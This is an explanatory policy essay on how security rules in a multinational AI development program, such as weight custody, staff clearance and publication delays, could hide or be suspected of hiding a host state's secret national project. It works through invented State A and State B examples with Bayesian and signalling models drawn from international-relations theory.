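# Security rules in a shared AI program and the suspicion of a hidden national project

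## What a shared AI program is and why its security rules would be suspected

A shared AI program is a project to develop advanced AI that several governments fund and oversee together. The idea borrows from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments jointly built and manage the instruments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sketched a "CERN for AI", a single civilian project in which many countries and companies would pool their resources. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires governments to "meaningfully" oversee the project as well as sponsor it, so a country that pays but has no say would hardly count as a member.

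A shared AI program would own something that outsiders badly want to steal, so its members would need security rules. A security rule here means any restriction on access, staff, publication, location or pace that a member justifies as necessary to protect the program. The member that administers these rules may also have a hidden national project, an undeclared AI effort of its own alongside the shared one. A partner that keeps waiting for clearances or permission to publish may start to wonder whether the delays protect the shared program or a project of that member's own.

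As of December 2026, no shared AI program includes rival powers, but seven allied states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched one on December 2. The European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI, is a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed an initial €800 million over five years, and the participating states plan to lend 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The founders want to practice open science, which leaves less room for suspicion than secrecy would. But they have not yet said which sites will supply the chip time, how the states will divide the hours, or under what licences the laboratory will publish its results and models, according to Libnanews in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens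 lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

Rivals cooperate much less on AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. That call is for supervision of other people's AI and does not include joint development. The United States and China are discussing a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation. Any account of how the suspicion would develop between rivals therefore has to rely on older shared programs in atomic energy and satellites, current quarrels over AI restrictions, formal models, and untried proposals.

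### What a thief would get

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its answers improve. RAND, an American research organization, defines the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

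Computing power, or compute, means the specialized chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute, along with expensive data and algorithms, and the finished weights are the product of all this spending. RAND's researchers call them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The file may run to terabytes, which a handful of portable drives could hold, and copying it would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Because the owner keeps the original, they may not notice the copy. The thief can then run the model without the owner's safeguards.

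Thieves who stole the weights would get most of what the program had achieved up to that day. They would still need chips, which can't be copied over a network. They also wouldn't know how to train the next model, so the stolen one would become outdated if the program kept advancing. Knowledge of training methods is a separate asset that leaks mostly through people. Brundage worries in particular that if everyone in the collaboration knows every algorithmic improvement, a rival project outside will find it easier to keep up, especially where chips are not well controlled.

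Distillation is a weaker form of copying that needs no break-in. A developer trains a smaller model on the prompts and responses of a more advanced one, so that it learns to imitate the advanced model's abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying logs of other people's conversations with American models for this purpose. Locking the data center doesn't prevent this. The only defenses are limits on who may use the model and on what happens to its answers, which is one reason security rules tend to spread beyond the building that holds the weights.

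RAND's researchers set out five security levels for protecting AI model weights, from Level 1, which stops hobby hackers, to Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable espionage organizations in the world. AI Frontiers describes those organizations as having upwards of 1,000 people, including hackers, recruiters of human agents, and specialists who tamper with hardware before it is delivered. A program that included some great powers and left out others would presumably face attackers of that class. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 meaningfully distinct ways to attack the weights.

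Present-day companies are a long way from level 5. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures could not counter sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. Because the danger is real, a state with a bad motive for proposing strict rules in a shared program would not have to invent a reason for them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom the newspaper quotes, acknowledges that isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access could slow development.

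### The usual security rules

The most obvious rule is to keep the weights at one site. AI Frontiers describes hypothetical data centers modeled on the rooms where American agencies handle highly classified material, with thick walls, armed guards, no phones, and computers with no connection to outside networks. One such site is easier to guard than five. It also has to be in some country, and the member whose territory contains the program's data centers is the host.

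Another rule would divide the work into need-to-know compartments, so that each team sees only the part it needs. Brundage calls this segmentation, and it is meant to limit how much any single leaker or defector can give away. He is unsure about it and suggests only a pilot, because too much segmentation might make it impossible to win the trust of outsiders. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct read access to the full weights of the most advanced model, so the harshest measures would apply only to small groups.

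Staff clearance determines who can work on the program. In the United States, the standard government background check can take months or years. Investigators go through criminal and financial records, may interview friends and family, and sometimes use a polygraph, and monitoring continues afterward. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency began to require two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and AI Frontiers doubts that a purely American project could clear a large fraction of the people it would want. Clearance would be even harder in a program shared with a rival, which would have to admit the rival's citizens by design.

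The remaining rules control what leaves the program and how quickly. Under a publication delay, members hold back results for a fixed time so that outsiders cannot copy the methods while they are new. Export limits restrict where chips, software and models may go, and they can cover remote access as well as shipments. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that Beijing opposed the measure.

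Limits on pace differ from the other security rules because they can restrain the program itself even when theft is not a threat. Members might agree to stop and test a model each time they increase its training compute by a set factor, or to pause for some months when a new ability worries them. Forethought treats the ability to pause as one of the main reasons to have an international project, and pairs it with a promise by members to ban training of the most advanced models outside the project. A hidden national project would break that promise. Without such a promise, a member may legitimately run a national effort, and the complaint against it would be about concealment or misuse of the shared rules.

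### State A and State B

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. State A hosts the data centers of a shared AI program. State B pays 40% of the cost and sends staff. The members have adopted three rules:

- The weights never leave A's site.
- A clears all staff, including B's.
- The program holds back its results for six months.

All three rules have a reasonable defense. A second copy of the weights in B would give thieves a second target. If each state cleared its own people, a spy would only have to get past the less careful state. The six-month delay keeps outsiders from immediately seeing, for free, methods that A and B have paid for.

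B, by contrast, has paid for two fifths of the model but holds no copy of it. Its engineers can work in the program only if A's investigators approve them, and its universities and companies at home read about the results six months late. Suppose several of B's best people have been waiting nine months for clearance, while A's people started in the first week. Officials in B begin to say that A is using security to hold them back while it builds something of its own.

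### Three claims inside one suspicion

That accusation contains three separate claims:

1. The rule harms B more than it harms A.
2. A intends the harm.
3. A hidden national project in A benefits from it.

These three claims need not all be true at once, though they are easy to treat as one. Brundage does so, reasonably enough for his purpose, when he warns against voting rules that would let a member with a secret AI project slow the collaboration and "buy time to catch up". In his scenario, all three are true.

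In the case of the nine-month wait, A's engineers may have started in the first week because they already held clearances from earlier defense work, while B's engineers had none that A recognized. The official who wrote the rule may have copied it from A's defense ministry without considering B. B is still worse off, and can prove it from its own personnel records. In that case, only the first of the two claims would be true.

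Or suppose that A does mean to hold B back, but has no secret laboratory. Its trade ministry may like the six-month delay because A's companies are strong in the same field and don't want better-informed competitors in B. Its diplomats may like having the only copy of the weights because B then has to stay on good terms with A in other negotiations. B could search every data center in A, find no secret laboratory, and still be right that A was using the rules against it. A's stated security reason would then be a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason for the restriction, or not the whole of it. A may honestly fear thieves and also be quite pleased that B depends on it, and the same official may feel both.

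The third claim can also hold without the second. A's intelligence service might run a secret AI laboratory that the shared program's security office doesn't know about. Compartments make such ignorance fairly likely. Slow clearances would then delay the program and give the laboratory more time, even though nobody intended this. If B discovered the laboratory, it would have good reason to be angry, particularly if A had promised not to do such work. But the discovery would not show that A wrote the clearance rule to help the laboratory.

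Even if A has a hidden project, the project may not gain from a given rule. If A's laboratory depends on results that it quietly takes from the shared program, a limit on the program's pace slows the laboratory too. The publication delay would help it much more, since A could read the results on the first day while everyone outside waited. B would have to consider separately whether each rule helps a hidden project.

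The three claims also call for different evidence and different responses. B can measure unequal harm on its own by counting weeks lost and people turned away, and it can ask for faster clearance without accusing anyone. To show intent, B needs to know what A's officials expected the rule to do and whether they turned down a milder rule that would have protected the program equally well. Proof of intent would make A unfit to run the rules alone, whatever else A was doing. A hidden project would sit outside the shared program, and the program's records may hold no trace of it. If B found one, faster clearance would not be a remedy, and B would have to decide whether to keep paying its 40%.

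## How a security rule can favor one member

A security rule favors one member when it leaves that member with more knowledge of the shared AI, or more power to use it, than its contribution justifies. In the invented case, State A hosts the program and State B pays 40%. Six kinds of rule could favor A. Each also has a legitimate purpose, so B needs to observe something that would be different if A had another reason for the rule.

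### Custody of the weights

If the weights never leave A's site, A has the finished model and B has only remote access to it. B's engineers can query the model for as long as A allows it. A's engineers can also query it and, unless somebody stops them, copy the weights or train the model further for a purpose that B never hears about.

The advantage grows if the model helps to build its successor, and some evidence suggests that current models do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic. It estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement,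 AI that helps to build better AI). B would share in such a speed-up if its researchers could use the shared model as freely as A's do, but custody lets A decide whether they can.

Besides preventing theft, another honest reason to keep the weights in one place is to monitor how people use the model. This requires watching every running copy, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few data centers. The paper adds that another party should be able to verify the security there, including the protection against insiders. Partners can also have honest reasons for wanting a copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a jointly owned pilot project, mentions that running the model at several sites in the member states could be faster and more efficient.

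B can judge A's stated reason partly by how A's own ministries reach the model. If A is worried about theft, its defense ministry should have to use the same guarded connection as B, because an extra copy at the ministry would be an extra target. A private copy there would be hard to reconcile with the reason A gave.

### Need-to-know compartments

Without compartments, access to a program's secrets tends to spread. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that collecting data and training a model involve so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) The paper describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to what and looks for ways to reduce it.

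A member shut out of some compartments loses more knowledge than the number of those compartments suggests, because much of the skill in training a model lies in how the parts fit together. For example, a choice of training data may only make sense to someone who knows how the tests work. Suppose the program has ten compartments and B has people in three of them. B is present in 30% of the compartments but can connect only 3 of the 45 possible pairs, about 7%. If A has people in every compartment, together they can connect all 45.

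B can check the access records to see whether a person's job determines what they see. If it does, a test engineer from B should see whatever a test engineer from A sees. B can also check which supervisors are allowed to cross the boundaries to assemble the whole model. They might all come from A because A had the most experienced people when the program began, which B can check against their careers. A's hold on those posts would be harder to explain if B's engineers gained the same experience over several years and still never got them.

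### Staff clearance

B's engineers can't learn what the program's engineers know unless they are admitted. A's investigators decide who is admitted, so in effect they also decide how many people in B will know how to train an advanced model in five years. A also makes a smaller gain, because B's specialists have to tell its investigators about their money, families and travel to get clearance, which leaves A with files on many of B's best scientists.

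The worry behind the rule is reasonable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a researcher who visits home in an adversarial country and faces pressure from officials to disclose research ideas before being able to leave. It also mentions employees who might release the weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. Employees of any nationality might do that, so a clearance system that checked only B's people for this second risk would be suspicious.

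Governments sometimes restrict access by nationality. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. A similar rule in a shared program would put all of B's staff in the same access category.

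To tell caution from pretext, B would need to compare waiting times and refusals for applicants from A and B who want the same job and have similar foreign ties. Comparing only the two national averages can be badly misleading, as a later worked example shows.

### Publication delay

Companies already withhold results for fear of helping their competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November 2026 report on the company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Outsiders therefore could not judge how convincing the data were. OpenAI weighed a similar risk and decided to publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the company's chief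 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that measurements from its training runs would give competitors a clearer picture but thought that shared safety measures mattered more. So even when the risk is real, a program still has to decide how much to withhold and for how long.

B's universities and companies read the results six months after A's people do, and how much they lose from the delay depends on how fast the technology advances. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

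In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. The newest measurement, from November 20, is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. Nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so four months is a fair round figure for this kind of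 task.

If *d* is the delay and *T* the doubling time, the longer horizon exceeds the shorter one by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*) = 2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

With a doubling time of four months, six months is one and a half doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.8. The factor is about 2.6 with METR's doubling time of 131 days, and between 2.6 and 3.2 if the four-month figure is off by up to 10% either way.

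Suppose B's universities read today about a model that the program finished six months ago and that could do four-hour tasks. The program's current model can do tasks of about 11 hours. A year later, after three more doublings, the two figures are 32 hours and about 90. The ratio has not changed, but the gap has grown from 7 hours to 58.

The calculation assumes that B learns only from publications. But B's staff in the program would know some of the results, and other laboratories might discover the same methods, so the real lag could be shorter. It could also be longer if B's engineers need more time than A's to turn a paper into a working model.

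#### Why task length is not strategic advantage

A factor of 2.8 in task length doesn't make A 2.8 times as powerful. METR warns against much weaker conclusions. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. The human times are for people new to the job who know little about the surrounding project. So a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean the model can replace a professional for a working day.

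Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. How much B loses from a factor of 2.8 therefore depends on where on the scale that factor falls.

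Progress on real work may also be slower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that AI systems complete tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80% reliability. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. If the doubling time on real work were eight months, task length would grow by a factor of only 1.7 during a six-month delay.

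Judgment is even harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A state choosing a research direction would get less help from the model than the coding trend suggests.

Strategic advantage also depends on how many chips a state has to run the model, and on whether the extra ability makes some new act possible. Suppose a specialist needs eight hours to find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If A's model has a horizon of 11 hours and B's has a horizon of 4, A's model would be expected to succeed more than half the time and B's less than half. The delay matters a great deal to B until its own model's horizon passes eight hours, and much less afterward for that kind of attack.

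B's most useful check is whether A's companies and universities also wait six months, which it can judge from the dates of their patents and products. If a company in A keeps selling products that rely on methods the program has not yet published, the results are reaching someone outside the program but not reaching B.

### Location of the hardware

If A hosts the data centers, it gets the construction work, the jobs, and engineers who learn to run a very large cluster. It also has physical control of the machines. As long as the members get along, that may hardly matter to B, which can use the machines remotely. In a dispute, however, A's courts and police would have jurisdiction over everything there that B had helped pay for.

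The June directive shows how fast users can lose access. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the two models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning or any contractual remedy. This was a company's product rather than a joint program, and American users lost access too. A partner in a shared program might get better written terms, but it would still depend on the host to honor them.

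Forethought's proposal would place half the computing power in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and partly because the US would otherwise be less likely to join. Even so, it includes technical locks in case the US takes full control of the data centers once the project has succeeded. There may be few other candidates for host, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of frontier computing power.

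Suppose A says that only its own territory is secure enough, and B offers a site that meets the same written standard for guards, networks and staff. If A's specialists approve the site and A still refuses it, A has another reason besides security. That reason could be harmless, such as the price of electricity. In that case, A would still have used security as a pretext, but B would have no cause to suspect a secret laboratory.

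### Limits on pace

A limit on pace seems the fairest of the six rules, since everyone in the program stops together. It gives the program time to find out whether a model is dangerous before building a stronger one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a limit could work in a project run by the US government alone. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability from an agreed list. At formal checkpoints, the project could continue only if its staff made a positive case that continuing was safe.

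In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI set its threshold for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Safety specialists could honestly defend any of the three, but the choice would affect how long a shared program spent on testing. If the program increased its effective compute 64-fold, a twofold threshold would produce six checkpoints, a fourfold threshold three, and a sixfold threshold two. With a month of testing at each checkpoint, the twofold threshold would delay the program four months longer than the sixfold one.

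A pause gives a member of the program an advantage only if that member can keep working somewhere else. That member may not be the host. If B had a hidden project that was behind the shared program, B would have a reason to keep raising new safety concerns, because each pause would give its project time to catch up.

B should look at who can see the evidence for a pause. If the members set the trigger in advance and B's staff can rerun the test, B can check for itself whether the danger is real. If A calls a pause based on intelligence it can't share, B has to take A's word for it. A real emergency might also rest on secret intelligence, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that the pause is a pretext.

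### How a hidden project multiplies the gain

If A has no hidden project, much of the advantage these rules give it goes unused. Its ten specialists work in ten compartments and each know one part, and the rule that keeps B's engineers apart also forbids A's specialists to compare notes. At a national laboratory, they can combine what they know. An engineer finishes two years in the shared program, takes a job at the laboratory, and brings what she remembers, and her colleagues from the other compartments do the same. This sets off no alarm because no file has to leave the shared program's building.

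B's engineers also go home, but they know only three of the ten parts. If B opened its own laboratory, it would have to rediscover the other seven.

The delays caused by different rules also add up. Suppose A's laboratory has caught up with the shared program when the members agree to a three-month pause, and the laboratory keeps working at its old speed. B's researchers at home were already six months behind because of the publication delay. Once the pause affects what is published, they are nine months behind A's laboratory. If task length doubles every four months, the laboratory's lead in task length grows from a factor of about 2.8 to about 4.8.

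This estimate is generous to A, because a secret laboratory would probably advance more slowly than a program that several states pay for. A would have to hide the laboratory's chips or take them from other work. At half the program's speed, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of six weeks from the pause instead of three months.

### Why an honest host might insist on strict rules

Everything B has noticed so far could be true of a host with no second motive. A leak may simply harm A much more than B. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival that stole the weights could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. Only a state that was ahead when the program began has that advantage to lose.

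In a hypothetical example, a strict rule lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 5% and costs each member 3 billion euros in lost time. A theft would cost member A 100 billion euros and member B 30 billion. The rule therefore saves A an expected 5 billion, for a net gain of 2 billion, but saves B only 1.5 billion, for a net loss of 1.5 billion. A will argue for the rule and B against it, even though neither government is hiding anything.

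B might answer that A exaggerates the danger, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That point is reasonable but not very strong, because an owner may never notice that the weights were copied, and a thief would have little reason to announce it.

Strict security can also do the host a lot of harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that closing every route open to the most capable spies could take years, make a state much less competitive and deprive it of the foreign talent that its companies rely on. If A accepts those harms in its own laboratories as well as in the shared one, that is some evidence that it is sincere. Accepting them only in the shared program is much weaker evidence, because a host with a hidden project might not mind slowing the shared one.

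#### Unequal effect and intent

The two members may also differ in their exposure to spies, in which case a rule that treats every applicant alike will still produce unequal results. Suppose A's investigators refuse half of all applicants with close family in a certain third state and 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 10% of A's applicants have such family, compared with 40% of B's.

| | Applicants with family there | Refused among them | Refused among the rest | Refused overall |
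|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| State B | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

B's applicants are more than twice as likely to be turned away, although the investigators treat applicants with the same family ties in the same way. B can fairly ask for help with this unequal effect, but cannot infer intent from it. If the investigators refused 20% of B's applicants without such ties and only 5% of A's, differences in family ties could not explain the gap, and A would have to give another reason.

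Equal treatment within each group doesn't fully clear A of suspicion, either. Its officials could have picked family ties as the criterion because they knew whom it would exclude. B would learn more by showing A the figures and proposing an equally safe but milder rule, perhaps a longer interview instead of a refusal. A would have little reason to reject that rule if it only wanted security, but it would need a new objection if it wanted to keep B's people out.

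#### The member that complains

B's motives deserve the same scrutiny. A government that wanted the technology for its own hidden project would complain that the rules were too strict and ask for a copy of the weights, more of its citizens in more compartments, and earlier publication, but so would an honest partner.

A can test them in much the same way. If B says it needs its own copy because the connection is too slow, A can offer a faster connection with guaranteed capacity. If speed is all B wants, it should accept. If B still insists on a copy, it wants more than speed, but that doesn't mean it has a secret laboratory. After June 2026, B could be afraid that A will one day switch the model off.

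## Why a partner cannot tell caution from advantage-seeking

B needs access logs, waiting times and patent dates to test A's reasons, but A controls many of those records. Often B will know only that A has imposed another rule, and B's officials must decide how much that alone should change their view of A's motives.

### How much one rule proves

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The new odds that the suspicion is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false.

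To keep the example small, suppose that A is one of two kinds of host. A cautious A has no hidden national project and wants only to protect the program. An advantage-seeking A has such a project and uses the rules to help it. B's officials start with a 20% belief that A is the second kind, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They guess that an advantage-seeking A would impose a given rule with probability 0.9 and a cautious A with probability 0.6. When A imposes the rule, the new odds are

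0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375

and the new belief is 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. The rule has moved B by only seven points, because honest hosts impose most of the same rules. After five such rules, if each counts as separate evidence, the odds are 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9 and the belief is about 65%. B now thinks A is probably cheating, although no single rule gave it much reason to.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the probability that a cautious host would impose each rule. If B's officials put that probability at 0.8 instead of 0.6, five rules would raise their suspicion only to 31%. A's officials will probably find 0.8 more natural because they have worked under strict rules throughout their careers. The two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about how much suspicion those facts justify.

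A's decision not to impose a rule would be stronger evidence. An advantage-seeking A forgoes a rule with probability 0.1 and a cautious A with probability 0.4, so B's belief that A is seeking advantage would fall from 20% to about 6%. But an advantage-seeking A that anticipated this might forgo a rule it didn't need in order to look cautious.

### Why five rules are not five pieces of evidence

Multiplying by 1.5 five times assumes that a host of either kind is no more or less likely to impose one rule if it has imposed another. That is doubtful, because the rules usually come from the same office. If A's defense ministry has a manual that contains all five, a host that adopts the first will adopt the rest. The other four rules then add no evidence, and B's belief should stay at 27%.

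In a less extreme and more realistic case, half of all cautious hosts are strict and impose each rule with probability 0.9, while the other half are relaxed and impose each with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the first rule still raises B's belief that A is seeking an advantage to 27%. But the chance that a cautious host imposes all five rules is now about 0.30, compared with 0.59 for an advantage-seeking host, so B's belief rises only to 33%. Further rules barely change it, because B has already learned that A is either a strict cautious host or an advantage-seeking one, and in this example the two behave identically.

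Dependence between the rules can also make the evidence stronger. If five rules from five different offices all kept B's engineers away from the same piece of knowledge, that pattern would be stronger grounds for suspicion than the number of rules alone. B would have to look at what the rules have in common, which is harder than counting them.

### Whether to stay

B also has to decide what to do with its belief. Suppose that B gains 3 from the program if A is honest, loses 7 if A is cheating, and gets 0 if it stays out. The loss is larger than the gain because a cheated B has paid 40% of the cost of strengthening a rival. If *p* is B's belief that A is cheating, staying is worth

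3(1 − *p*) − 7*p* = 3 − 10*p*

which is positive only while *p* is below 30%. At 20%, staying is worth 1. After the first rule it is worth about 0.3. A second rule, if independent of the first, raises B's belief to 36%, and staying is now worth −0.6.

So B should leave after two rules, even though it still thinks A is probably honest. With the strict and relaxed hosts from the previous example, the second rule raises B's suspicion to 31%, which is just enough for B to leave. An honest host can lose its partner this way without having done anything wrong.

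The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If an arrangement cut B's loss from 7 to 3, the threshold would rise to 50%, and B could stay even if it were much more suspicious.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why honest intentions are not enough. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so German trade was vulnerable whatever the British intended. In the shared program, one guarded site protects the weights from thieves but also gives A the power to cut B off.

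Jervis uses the story of the stag hunt to show how cooperation can fail even when everybody wants it. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. If one hunter voices doubt about another, the others start to fear that he is about to leave, which makes them more likely to leave first. A formal complaint from B about a hidden project could have the same effect, since A may take it as a sign that B is preparing to quit.

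Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, the 7 in B's calculation, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for better evidence. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. B's ministers would have a similar argument about whether their country could safely stay behind A in AI for two years.

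Jervis suggests inspection. He also suggests splitting a large exchange into a series of small ones, so that neither side risks much before it sees what the other has done. B could pay its share every three months and stop if A broke a promise. This works as long as no single step is worth much more than the others. If the last model the program trains is worth more than all the earlier ones together, an advantage-seeking A will keep every promise until the program reaches that model.

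### Signals that a cheating host would not send

A can tell B that it has no hidden project, but a cheating host would say the same. A signal is evidence only if a cheating host would be less willing to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that its citizens will punish it for breaking, or it can sink costs by paying for something up front, as when it mobilizes troops. In the shared program, A could tie its hands by passing a law against national projects outside the program, or sink costs by paying for a data center in B.

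Spending money is not enough for A to earn B's trust, meaning B's belief that A would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Suppose that B's continued membership is worth 4 to an honest A and 6 to a cheating A, which also feeds the results to its own laboratory. If A spends 3 on a data center in B, either kind of host comes out ahead, so B learns nothing. If the data center costs 5, only a cheating host would gain by building it. B would do better to ask for something that hurts a cheating host more, such as unannounced visits to any large data center in A. If an honest A would lose 1 from the disruption and a cheating A would lose 8 from exposure, only the honest one will agree.

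Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Eastern Europe in the late 1980s reassured the West because an expansionist Soviet leader would have been giving up the control he wanted.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had people play Kydd's version of the security dilemma in a laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects that the theory predicts. That counts against the pessimistic view that states must always assume the worst about each other. Still, the players were not governments and had no secret services to protect.

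#### Why advanced AI makes reassurance harder

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to a scenario in which the United States gets powerful AI first and wants to convince its rivals that it won't use that AI to threaten their survival. The host of a shared program would face both of the main problems they describe, although their paper is not about shared programs.

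They call one the power shift problem. A signal that is a real sacrifice today may be trivial once a state has gained enormously from AI, so an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained, wait, and break its word later. In the example, if the cheating A expects to gain 50 from its laboratory instead of 6, it may accept many inspections of other sites in the meantime. Fearon's first kind of signal also becomes weaker. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A's voters might not punish their leader either.

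The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Most formal models of costly signals treat them as fixed, but new people take office and the old ones change their minds, perhaps because so much power is suddenly within reach. Even if A proved beyond doubt that its present government is honest, B would still have to worry about the next one. Jervis had made much the same point about leaders who cannot bind their successors.

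Because of these problems, Patell and Guest also look at what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what its rivals fear. These don't require B to judge A's character, but they are much harder to devise, and several of the paper's suggestions depend on technology that does not exist yet.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about uncertain rivals, since a modest increase in confidence may be enough to keep them from acting. B is in that position at 36%, and needs only a reason to go back below 30%, not proof that A is honest.

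### How secrecy blocks the evidence

An honest A could clear itself with a record of every large data center in the country, what ran on the chips, and where the best AI engineers work. But that record would also expose A's military and intelligence work, most of which has nothing to do with the program. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of using costly signals. Arms inspectors have long faced the same trade-off.

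Suppose that B asks to see the computers of A's intelligence service. A would certainly refuse if it were cheating, but even an honest A would refuse with a probability of, say, 0.95. The refusal therefore raises B's estimate of the probability that A is cheating only from 20% to about 21%. B would be unfair to treat the refusal as an admission, but A has lost the chance to show that it is honest.

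A denial from A's negotiators would not help much either, because compartments could keep them, like the program's own security office, from knowing about a secret laboratory.

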